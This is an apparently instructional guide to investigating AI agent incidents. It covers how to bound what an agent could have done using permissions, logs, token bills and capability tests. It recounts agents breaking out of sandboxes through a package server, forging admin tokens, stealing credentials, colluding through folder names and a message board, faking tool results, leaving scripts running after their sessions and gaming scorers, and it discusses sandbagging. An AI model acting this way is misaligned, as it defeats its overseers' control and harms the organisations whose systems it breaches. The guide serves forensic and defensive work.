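Investigators need to know the agent's *effective permissions*, meaning everything it could actually reach, including through credentials it could find. The helpdesk company's managers say that the agent had access only to support tickets, but it could also read a configuration file containing a database password. The managers' account is therefore not enough to rule out the two of the four remaining histories in which the agent copied the customer records, or to conclude that an outsider copied them.

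### Computing effective permissions

The calculation has four steps:

1. List what the company had granted the agent at the time, including accounts, tools, readable files and network routes.
2. Add every password, key and token that the agent could read with that access.
3. Add every system that would accept one of those credentials, if the agent also had a network route to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new.

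Suppose the helpdesk agent could run commands on the helpdesk server and open web pages. The password in the configuration file belongs to the backup job's database account, which can read every table but change none.

| Round | New access | How the agent could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Tickets, files on the helpdesk server, the web | The company granted it |
| 1 | All 200,000 customer records, and the folder of old backups | The password in the configuration file opens both |
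| 2 | The company's bulk mailing service | A settings table in the database contains the key |
| 3 | Nothing new | |

Access meant for tickets therefore covered the whole database. The list also shows that the agent could have taken the records from an old backup, so a database log with no trace of the agent would not rule out that it took them. The agent could also have emailed customers, so the mailing service's logs are worth requesting.

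Step 3 requires both a credential and a network route. Network restrictions blocked outside machines from Hugging Face's code repositories, so the agents who had found a key to the repositories also needed the VPN key they took 46 minutes later. They could have reached the code from then on, but OpenAI dates the VPN connection they used to download it to more than 26 hours later. Effective permissions give the earliest time an action was possible, and other records are needed to show when it happened.

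An agent may also have read a password weeks earlier and saved it in its notes. Investigators should therefore list every credential that the agent could ever have read and that still worked during the period in question. They should include doubtful items too, because listing an item the agent could not use only leaves more actions possible, while omitting one it could use can lead them to wrongly rule out an action.

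Tallam uses a similar term differently. Tallam's "effective capability set" contains only the permissions that every person and agent in a chain of delegation holds, minus any that have expired. If a manager can read the whole database but gives the agent access only to tickets, the set contains only access to tickets. The set can only shrink as the chain gets longer, whereas the list in the table grows with each round. Anything on the list but outside Tallam's set is something the agent could have done without authority.

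The calculation fails once an agent can reach the open web, because step 2 then includes every credential exposed there, and nobody can list them all. Besides the 14 Hugging Face credentials, the OpenAI agents found a login for Organization 1's storage platform in a public archive of pasted text. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials once they could run code at Hugging Face. If an agent had web access, investigators can rule out its use of an outside system only with that system's own records.

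### Stated, configured and enforced limits

Companies often describe an agent's limits without saying what kept the agent within them. A *stated* limit is an instruction to the agent. A *configured* limit is a setting that should block an action. An *enforced* limit has a working component that blocks the action and records its refusals.

| Limit | Helpdesk example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
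| Stated | The prompt tells the agent to use only ticket data | A guess about how the agent would behave |
| Configured | A settings file gives the backup account read-only access | An exclusion, if someone shows that the setting was in force |
| Enforced | The database refuses attempts to change records from that account, and logs each refusal | "Ruled out", for as long as the database was intact |

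The ExploitGym instructions told each agent to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. According to METR, agents discussed this limit at length and worked hard to get around it. When the attack began, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them took part, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task. A stated limit can also be false. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

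Configured limits are better evidence, but investigators need the settings for the particular run. Some of OpenAI's research sandboxes had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a controlled cache. On May 8 an agent in a training run without internet access could not open the Google Drive links its task required. Five days later, agents in a different training run could search the web through the cache, and one used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file.

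### How refusals, token logs and old settings become evidence

A logged refusal shows that a component was blocking that kind of request at the time, but not that later requests would fail. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server on July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed at 12:56. About 35 hours later, an agent got through to a public bug-tracking site.

The three failed attempts returned error code 400, which servers generally use for malformed requests. They usually return 401 or 403 when the requester lacks permission. An agent that gets a 400 may only need to rephrase its request, so these errors were weak evidence that the route was closed.

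If the log contains no refusals, either nobody made a forbidden request or the component that refuses them did not record failures. Tallam argues that audit records must distinguish "this record is missing" from "no action occurred here". If a log does not make this distinction, investigators can make a forbidden request on a copy of the system with its old settings and check whether the refusal appears in the log.

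Logs of issued tokens, the strings that programs present in place of passwords, show when someone gained a permission and how long it lasted. On July 9 agents obtained tokens for OpenAI's package server that were valid for a year and required no login. Closing the page that issued them would not by itself have canceled them, so an investigator would also have to look for a record of their cancellation.

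Agents became administrators of the package server in two ways that would look different in such a log. In one, on June 26, an agent used its ordinary login to get a genuine refresh token, which programs exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. It submitted this with a forged administrator token whose signature was invalid. The server should have rejected the forgery, but it returned a new administrator token with a valid signature. If the server logged the exchange, the entry would show an ordinary login receiving administrator rights.

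On July 13, agents ran their own code on the server, stole its signing key and used it to make an administrator token. The server had not issued this token, so the log of issued tokens would have no entry for it. Investigators can look for forged tokens by comparing the tokens that were used with those in the log. If a used token is missing from the log, either the token was forged or the log is incomplete.

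Settings also change, often because of the incident itself. At 16:48 on July 19 an agent created an administrator account on the package server, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning. A list of accounts saved every day at noon would not have included it. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. That day they also cut the sandboxes off from the package server and, at first, blocked all their outgoing connections. Someone who inspected the settings the next day would have concluded that the attack was impossible.

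Investigators therefore need the history of the settings, including changes the agents made. On the afternoon of July 19, agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers, in OpenAI's public cloud. OpenAI says this may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. Network diagrams drawn before then would not show the load balancers.

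### The package server as a way out

The ExploitGym sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from OpenAI's package store, an Artifactory server that downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on. Hugging Face describes this server as one of the agents' main permitted routes to the internet.

Agents discovered how to make the package server fetch other addresses. This is called server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make a request that the attacker could not make directly. On the night of July 9, OpenAI's network controls refused an agent's attempt to connect to the internet, and the agent then got online through the package server. The refusal is good evidence that the direct connection failed, but not that the agent stayed offline.

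Agents used their ability to fetch pages to act on the web, not just read it, by combining the package server with two public services. They used one, meant for testing web requests, to build a very long address that contained an entire web page, including a small program. They then had the other, a screenshot service, open the address. The service's browser ran the program, which queried other sites and wrote their responses onto the page, and the agents read the responses from the screenshot. In one case, they used this method with a stolen Hugging Face credential to obtain cloud storage credentials.

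An investigator with only OpenAI's intended setup could have drawn several reasonable but false conclusions:

| Exclusion | Why it was wrong |
|---|---|
| The agents could not reach the internet | The package server relayed their requests |
| The agents could not communicate with one another | They wrote messages in folder names on the package server |
| The agents could use the package server but not control it | They gained administrator access on June 26 and again on July 13 |
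| The agents had no Hugging Face accounts from which to upload files | They found other users' credentials in a public dataset |

The second exclusion failed without a break-in. METR notes that the minimal permissions needed to install packages also let agents create the folders. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all used the same server, which didn't hide one user's activity from another. When investigators work out effective permissions, they should therefore treat every shared service as a possible route between its users.

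OpenAI's records contradicted the first exclusion well before July. Agents had reached the internet through the package server on May 26, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around that time. After the flaws used so far were blocked, the server was still useful to the agents because it accepted requests from sandboxes and connected to the internet.

The same kind of mistake was possible at Hugging Face. The control program that agents started on its servers fetched its commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform and uploaded the results there. An investigator who looked for connections between the attackers' machine and those servers could have found none and wrongly concluded that nobody was controlling the servers.

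### Writing exclusions with their conditions

Permissions and network settings are still useful if investigators state what each exclusion depends on. Instead of "The agents had no internet access," they could write "No agent in this run reached the internet, unless the package server relayed a request, the run could use the web cache, or the agent could reach another machine with its own connection." They can then check the first condition against the package server's outgoing traffic, preferably as logged by a separate network device, the second against the run's saved settings, and the third against a list of the machines the run could reach.

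The wording also needs a general condition for unknown routes, such as "or the agent used a flaw in a component it could reach". The settings do not show whether a particular agent was capable of finding such a flaw.

A limit also rules out an action only if the component enforcing it was intact. Agents had administrator access to OpenAI's package server from June 26 until responders took it offline on July 5. OpenAI reports no administrator access to the rebuilt server before July 13, and says the agents' first attempts to gain it after obtaining the year-long tokens failed. The server's refusals are therefore better evidence for the week after the rebuild than for the days before or after that week.

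Even the refusals logged that week are doubtful if investigators copied the log after July 13, when agents became administrators again. OpenAI preserved the old server's storage on July 5, but agents had already controlled that server for more than a week.

Monitoring tools need the same check. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An investigator can cite the absence of later alerts as evidence only if nobody used those credentials to interfere with the sensors.

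### Exclusions that the records did support

One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials that identified it as that server. Kubernetes, the software that manages Hugging Face's clusters, let the agent read information about the server and the program running there. Kubernetes then denied the agent's requests to list resources across the wider cluster and to read Kubernetes Secrets, which store passwords and keys.

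Those denials support only the conclusion that this agent did not read the cluster's Secrets with the server's credentials in these attempts. They do not rule out access by other agents, some of which did read Secrets with different credentials, or by this agent at another time, since it could have picked up a stronger credential from the message board. The conclusion also depends on Kubernetes having worked properly at the time. OpenAI does not date the attempts, and agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters that weekend, so the investigator would need to find out when the denials occurred and in which cluster. Finding the denials in Hugging Face's logs as well as in the agent's transcript would help, because some agents faked tool results.

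Permissions alone could not have ruled out tampering with Hugging Face's software. On July 13 agents used a stolen key to change a private code repository, propose the change for inclusion and trigger an automated build, which ran their code and sent a signal over the network. According to OpenAI, the proposal was closed and its branch deleted without the change reaching a release or Hugging Face's live systems. That account and Hugging Face's own check of its published software support ruling out tampering in the software the company released, but not in the build, where the agents' code ran.

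In the helpdesk case, the database account was read-only, so the investigators can write: "The agent did not change customer records in the database during the gap, unless one of these conditions was false."

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The backup account was read-only from 02:10 to 02:50 | The database's history of permission changes |
| The database enforced that setting | An attempt to change a record from that account on a copy of the database with the same settings |
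| The agent had no other working database credential | A search of its notes, old files and earlier transcripts |
| Nobody had taken control of the database server | The server's login records, and a comparison of its software with a clean copy |

They can also compare the current records with the previous night's backup if the agent could not have edited the backup. If a record changed during the gap and no employee or routine job accounts for it, one of the conditions may be false.

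The read-only setting does not rule out copying, and the agent's web access would have let it publish the file. All four histories therefore remain possible, and the fact that the agent was only supposed to handle tickets is not a reason to prefer the two in which someone else copied the records.

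## What time, tokens and money rule out

Permissions determine which systems an agent could reach, but not how much it could do there. Every call to the model takes time and uses tokens, and stolen data has to travel over some connection. Each of these gives an *upper bound*, a number that the true figure cannot exceed:

*most model calls = time elapsed ÷ shortest time per call × number of parallel runs*

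*most model calls = output tokens billed ÷ fewest output tokens per call*

*most data taken = data sent out × best compression ratio*

If two bounds apply to the same quantity, the smaller one counts. Suppose that on ordinary nights the helpdesk agent's fastest calls take three seconds and its shortest outputs are 60 tokens long. If it worked as a single run, the bounds are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Upper bound |
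|---|---|---|
| Model calls in the gap, from time | 2,400 seconds ÷ 3 | 800 |
| Model calls in the gap, from tokens | 90,000 tokens ÷ 60 | 1,500 |
| Model calls between 02:10 and 02:31 | 1,260 seconds ÷ 3 | 420 |
| Full records sent out, uncompressed | 12 MB ÷ 2 KB | 6,000 |
| Full records sent out, compressed five to one | 60 MB ÷ 2 KB | 30,000 |

The agent therefore made at most 800 calls in the gap, and at most 420 before the file appeared. The website's clock may be a minute off, so 440 is a safer limit than 420. Reading a password, copying some records and posting a file might take ten calls, so all four histories remain possible.

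A 2 KB record takes roughly 500 tokens to write out, so the token count means the model could have typed at most about 180 records in the gap. If the published file contains thousands, a program must have copied them, though the agent may have started that program.

### Tightening and checking the call limit

Combining time and tokens gives a tighter bound. Suppose the model writes at most 100 tokens a second. It needed at least 900 seconds to write 90,000 tokens, which leaves at most 1,500 seconds of the gap for everything else. The shortest call spends 0.6 seconds writing and 2.4 seconds on other steps, such as running the tool, so the agent made at most 625 calls.

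A token total and a cap on response length also give a minimum number of calls. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the cap, which a developer can set for each response, as a strict limit. If the helpdesk company had set it at 16,000 tokens, the agent would have needed at least six calls to use 90,000.

Some models can request several tools in one response, in which case the limit of 800 applies to model calls but not to tool calls. If each one takes at least 60 tokens to write, the token bound still limits the agent to 1,500 tool calls.

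The shortest call time anyone has measured may not be the shortest possible. The provider may have been faster on the night of the incident, or the operator may have switched to a faster model, so investigators should leave a margin for shorter calls.

Elapsed time can be uncertain too. METR estimated the missing times in its transcripts from moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. To test this method, METR predicted about 139,000 known times from their neighbors. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. At three seconds a call, an agent could make four calls in 12 seconds and 10,800 in nine hours. Because the steps are evenly spaced, the estimates also can't show how long any single call took.

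### How much data could have left

The 30,000 records in the table are 15% of the database. Investigators can replace the assumed five-to-one ratio with a measured one by compressing a copy of the database with the strongest tools available. The uncompressed figure of 6,000 is unreliable because agents do compress data. Of the 4,489 files that METR decoded from the OpenAI agents' message board, at least 82% were in compressed formats.

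Even if the compression ratio is right, the bound covers only full records. Names and email addresses might take up 100 bytes per customer, or 20 MB for all 200,000 customers. Compressed five to one, that would be 4 MB, which is less than the 12 MB that left. So the company can say that at most 15% of its full records went out through the firewall during the gap, but not that 85% of its customers are unaffected.

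The firewall's count also includes ordinary traffic. Many harnesses resend the whole conversation to the model provider with each call. If 300 calls sent 20 KB each, they account for 6 MB of the count, and at most 15,000 compressed records fit in the remainder. Investigators should subtract this traffic only if another record confirms it.

The bound doesn't limit what the agent read, or what someone else could take with its help. If the company keeps a copy of its backups with an outside storage service, the agent could send someone the password, which is only a few bytes long, and that person could download the entire database without any of it crossing the firewall.

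### Comparing the transcript with the bill

The provider counts tokens whether or not the harness saves the text. Subtracting the tokens in the transcript from the tokens billed therefore shows how much text is missing, including text that a container reset erased.

Suppose the bill for the helpdesk agent's whole shift shows 600,000 output tokens and the transcript accounts for 510,000. The missing 90,000 match the gap in the transcript, so the rest of the transcript is probably complete. If 130,000 were missing, either the transcript would have lost another 40,000 or another program would have used the same account. If the transcript contained more tokens than the bill, someone might have added text to it, or the agent might have used a second account.

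This comparison goes wrong if investigators count only the text they can read. Anthropic charges for all the tokens a model uses to reason, but returns at most a summary, and on its current models it returns no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also bills hidden reasoning as output, according to its guide to reasoning models, and reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response. Investigators should therefore add up the usage figures from the responses, if the harness saved them. Without those figures, hidden reasoning alone may explain a large difference.

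Smaller differences can also add up. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a developer asked an older OpenAI model to say hello world. The reply, "Hello, world!", used 214 output tokens, 192 of them for reasoning, which leaves 22 for text that should take about four. An excess of 18 tokens per call would come to 14,400 over 800 calls, or 16% of the helpdesk agent's 90,000 tokens. Investigators can measure the excess for the model in question with a few test requests.

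The usage figures also depend on the interface. A developer describes one case in *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*. The OpenAI-compatible interface to an older Gemini model reported 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175, so 142 tokens appeared only in the total. Google's cloud interface listed the same model's reasoning tokens separately.

Failed requests are harder to account for because a harness may repeat a request and save only the successful answer. OpenAI warns that a response can reach its token limit before it contains any visible text, and that the customer may still be billed for it. Investigators need to ask the provider how it billed any failed requests. OpenAI also bills for all the extra work its "pro" mode does to produce each answer.

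Investigators who know only how much was charged need to account for caching, because providers can store recently processed input and charge less when a customer sends it again. According to the forum answer *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, OpenAI includes cached input in the input total but bills it at a lower price. Dividing the charge by the lowest price that could apply gives an upper bound on the number of tokens. At invented prices of $5 per million new input tokens and 50 cents per million cached ones, a $10 charge could cover 2 million new tokens or 20 million cached ones. Output tokens have their own price, and caching doesn't change their number.

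Usage records can outlast the text they describe. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* says customers can export a year of usage data and filter it by user, model and API key (the password a program uses to reach the model). After about 30 days, once OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs have expired, a token count may be the only record left. The exports cover full days in UTC, so to isolate the usage in a 40-minute gap, investigators may have to subtract the calls they know about from the day's total.

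### When one call starts thousands of operations

A single call can start a script that performs thousands of operations, so a limit on calls does not cap the number of actions an agent can take. METR identified 5,161 files that the OpenAI agents posted on their message board between July 7 and July 13. The agents had split these files into 972,978 entries, almost 190 per file on average, and many agents used scripts to send them. An investigator who assumed one call per entry would have greatly overestimated the number of calls.

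Scripts can also keep running after the agent's transcript ends. METR traced one message, posted about 3.5 hours after the transcript's last entry, to a background script that posted whenever a certain program ran. METR thought the end of the transcript was probably missing, but the script may also have kept running after the agent stopped. Other agents set up scripts to report on the automatic scorer after they had submitted their answers and could no longer act. The time available to a script runs until someone stops it or shuts down its machine.

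The limit on calls is still useful for work that needs the model's judgment at each step. If 2,000 customers had been sent individual replies to their questions, and each reply was at least 60 tokens long, the replies would have taken at least 120,000 tokens. The helpdesk agent could not have written them all in the gap, because the bill shows only 90,000 tokens. But it could have used a short script to send 2,000 copies of one message.

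The data bound does not depend on the number of calls, because a script's traffic also has to cross the firewall. Whether all traffic had to cross it depends on how the network was configured.

### When agents pool their budgets

The formula for time includes multiplying by the number of parallel runs, which investigators may not know. The roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. A single agent at three seconds a call could have made about 129,000 calls in that time. The count was therefore compatible with Hugging Face's early description of one agent, although about 700 agents had taken part.

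With a group that large, the time limit rules out very little. If the 533 agents on the message board when the attack began had each made a call every three seconds throughout July 11, they would have made more than 15 million calls, about 2,000 times the number of actions Hugging Face recovered for that day.

Investigators can sometimes detect parallel runs by looking at short periods instead of averages. If the log shows two model calls within one second and each call takes at least three seconds, more than one run was active. The entries have to be model calls, since a script can produce many actions in a second.

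OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with different budgets, some large enough to run for days. It withheld the exact sizes from METR's published report. A project could also draw on more than one agent's budget. The agent that founded the message board handed its notes to a successor with a much larger remaining budget. The successor then gave assignments to other agents, which passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that originated with the successor. To set an upper limit on what such a project could have done, investigators have to add up the budgets of all the agents that might have helped.

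OpenAI trains its models to start a small number of helpers, called subagents, when they have a tool for doing so. The budget for a run should therefore include any subagents it started.

Agents behaved differently as their budgets ran out. Some looked for other agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin the tasks they were working on. One agent that agreed tried to force its container to reset, and its transcript ended right after the attempt. An investigator who knew only that the agent had little budget left might have concluded that it had used it all. Comparing the tokens a run used with its budget would help show whether a reset attempt or an exhausted budget ended the run.

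METR made a similar judgment about the many agents that stopped early on July 12. It concluded that an outside process had probably killed them, because they all stopped together and METR had not seen them discuss budgets that would run out at the same time. It did not check the ends of their transcripts to confirm this.

A large budget can also make a history more likely. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. This could help investigators decide which runs to examine first, but they can't rule out a run just because its budget was small.

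### When the computing belongs to someone else

An agent's bill does not include work it does on other people's machines. The OpenAI agents used the Modal customer's container, whose application required no login, to run scripts and query other services with exposed credentials. On each Hugging Face server where they left their control program, it checked for instructions 17,280 times a day. That rate doesn't cap the number of actions, because one set of instructions could contain many commands.

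Data can move between outside machines in the same way. On July 12 an agent working in the Modal container downloaded a private 731 MB file from a Hugging Face user's account. A meter on OpenAI's network could have recorded the short commands that started the download but not the file. That evening, an agent downloaded the file again through OpenAI's package server. An investigator with only OpenAI's traffic records might have found only the second download, while someone who added up Hugging Face's outgoing traffic would have counted the file twice.

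The agents also downloaded a private 16 MB archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. A search for a single 16 MB upload would have found nothing, so any bound on how much data the agents sent out has to use the total across all connections.

The owners of borrowed machines may have records that the agent's operator lacks. Unusual processor use or traffic in the Modal customer's account, for example, could help investigators put an upper limit on how much the agents did there. In the helpdesk case, investigators should check whether the agent could read another program's key to a model provider. If it could, they need the bill for that key too, because the limit of 1,500 tool calls holds only if the agent had no more than the 90,000 tokens.

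## What capability tests can and cannot rule out

A history can fit the agent's permissions, time and tokens and still look too difficult for the model. Investigators may then turn to tests of what the model can do. The hardest thing that tests suggest a model can do is its *capability ceiling*. The argument from it is that the model could not do X in tests, so it did not do X in the incident. This needs five premises:

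- The testers used the same version of the model.
- The model's tools were at least as good in the tests as in the incident.
- The model made a full effort in the tests.
- The test tasks were similar to X.
- The model had at least as much time and as many attempts in the tests as in the incident.

The case of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, shows how the argument can mislead. In July, an agent running this model used an exploit to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The research prototype had already used the same exploit there. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the model failed every attempt to take over the network. Someone who knew only this result might have doubted that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol could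 run commands on a real company's servers.

### What a series of failures shows

If a model has probability *p* of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

*highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For more than about 20 attempts, this is close to 3 divided by *n*. The last column of the table applies the bound to a group that makes 700 attempts, roughly the number of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack.

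| Attempts in testing, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 700 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 41,000 | 0.007% | 5% |

A model that fails a task twenty times out of twenty could still have a success rate of one in seven. To show with 95% confidence that 700 agents, each trying once, had no more than a 5% chance of at least one success among them, testers would need about 41,000 failures without a success.

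The attempts may not be independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A 1% success rate on a type of task could mean that the model has a 1% chance on every example, or that it always succeeds on one example in a hundred and always fails on the rest. In the second case, 700 attempts at one of the other examples would all fail. Testing the exact step in dispute avoids this problem.

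### Why one agent's ceiling does not limit a group

A group that shares its discoveries can do much more than its members could separately. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of working out each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three, so the chance that any of 700 separate agents does it is about 0.07%. If agents post each working method and the others can follow it, the group needs only one success per step. With 700 attempts at each step, the group has a 99.7% chance of completing the attack.

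These numbers are invented, but METR found the same effect in the message board's records. Agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked their own tasks to get information for the others. A test of one agent in its own sandbox would not measure this effect.

### How fast the ceilings moved in 2026

AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attack takes 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. In both, the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens.

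AISI has since built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

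| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
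| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which warned against reading too much into the failure on Cooling Tower. The model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test hardly measured its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had solved Cooling Tower. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but after the second report, a claim that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower would have to specify the earlier version.

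GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so by the same arithmetic as before, its true success rate on this range is probably at least 78%, though it might be lower elsewhere. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

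The same model can appear to have a different capability limit on a different test. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones, although it had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges but only 14% of the "Easy" ones. Human rankings of difficulty are thus a poor guide to what a model will find difficult, and an agent that failed an apparently easier task may still have been able to do a harder one.

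### When the test holds the model back

Testers limit how many tokens a model can use, mostly to control costs, and a failure caused by the limit can look like a lack of ability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit under 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

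AISI also measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Extra tokens do not always help. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit, probably because it could not check its answers the way it can check code by running it.

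Test scores also depend on the tools a model is given. AISI uses a simple harness to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that better ones would raise scores. For the 50-million-token tests, it added a tool that condenses earlier work to help the model keep track of long tasks. It couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the harness rather than the models. In 2024 AISI listed changes that could raise a model's abilities after testing, including web search, further training in a specialised field, and harnesses released by other developers. An investigator should check which of these the agent had on the day of the incident.

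An agent may also fail because the task is broken. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat on ExploitGym had usually been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because nobody could have exploited the software through the specified flaw. Failures on such tasks are not evidence about a model's skill. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that agent tests depend on many pieces of software, any of which may have bugs. Before counting a failure, testers should read the transcript and confirm that a person or another model can do the task.

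A model may also fail because it doesn't try. It may refuse a task that looks like an attack, which is why AISI and OpenAI switch off safeguards for these tests. Or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training a model on a correct solution restored its full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform. The higher score matters more to an investigator than the reason for it, provided the training did not teach the model something it could not do at the time of the incident.

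### Crediting the agent with too much skill

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a damaging attack required great skill. A leaked password, a public tool or a person's help may explain most of it. The account by OpenAI of the Hugging Face attack allows a judgment on each step:

| Step | What the agents used | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the internet | A previously unknown flaw in the package server | They could find and exploit new flaws |
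| Getting accounts that could upload files | 14 credentials in a public dataset | They could search |
| Querying outside websites | A public web-testing service and a public screenshot service | They could combine ordinary tools |
| Running the first command on a Hugging Face server | A flaw in how the server processed datasets | They could find and exploit a flaw in a live service |
| Running commands on further servers | The same exploit | They could repeat a known method |

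An agent that carried out only the last step may have had little of the skill needed for the first. According to The Decoder, the results on AISI's ranges in *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* don't show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skills or because it cannot sustain a plan through a long attack. A model that loses track of its plan in a 32-step attack may still carry out one step well if another agent does the planning.

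Access that testers grant can explain an agent's actions just as stolen credentials can. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. The incident is therefore evidence that the agents would take such action with internet access, but not that they could break out of a closed environment.

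Test scores can overstate skill in the same way. In July 2026 AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the answers that the ExploitGym agents learned to generate, so an agent could have received full marks without breaking into the software. A high score is good evidence of ability only if someone has checked how the model got it.

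### How a capability result changes the weight of a history

In the helpdesk case, suppose the public website requires anyone uploading a file to pass a check designed to keep out bots. The investigators run the same model with the same tools on the check 20 times, and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If the agent had time for ten independent attempts before 02:31, its chance of passing at least once could be as high as 78%, so the result is only weak evidence against the two histories in which the agent published the file.

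After 300 failures, the highest plausible success rate is 1%, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is no more than about 10%. An outsider would almost certainly pass the check. The likelihood ratio therefore favors publication by an outsider by about ten to one. The test does not rule out any of the four histories or show who copied the records.

Capability evidence is most useful for ruling out a proposed history that requires extreme speed, a great deal of work, or information the agent could not have obtained. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If an agent running that model took over a similar network in 20 minutes, investigators should suspect that it had help, such as a stolen password or another agent's notes, before concluding that it was 16 times faster than in its best test.

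AISI found a rough relationship between the time a task takes a skilled person and the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. The minimum is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. Suppose someone suggests that the helpdesk agent discovered a new flaw in the database software during the gap, a task that would take a skilled person a week. The agent made at most 625 calls. Even if it read 100,000 tokens in each, it used only about 63 million, far fewer than the billions predicted. This makes the suggestion unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because AISI reports wide variation around the trend and notes that the minimum may shift as models improve.

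Missing information can be a firmer limit than missing skill. No model can guess a random 20-character password through skill, so an agent that logged in with one must have got it from somewhere. Investigators have to consider the model's training as a possible source. According to OpenAI, the research prototype had been trained during the period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access through the package server. In July, agents running the prototype devised a new way to pass notes through the same server. A test of a model without that training could have underestimated how quickly the agents would find one another.

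### Testing the disputed step after the event

Published results rarely match an incident closely, so investigators may need a test of their own:

1. Build an isolated copy of the systems as they were just before the disputed step, including every file and credential the agent could reach.
2. Use the same model version, harness, tools and token budget, and give the model its transcript up to that point.
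3. Decide beforehand how many attempts to make and what counts as success.
4. Confirm that the step is possible, by having a person or another model do it.
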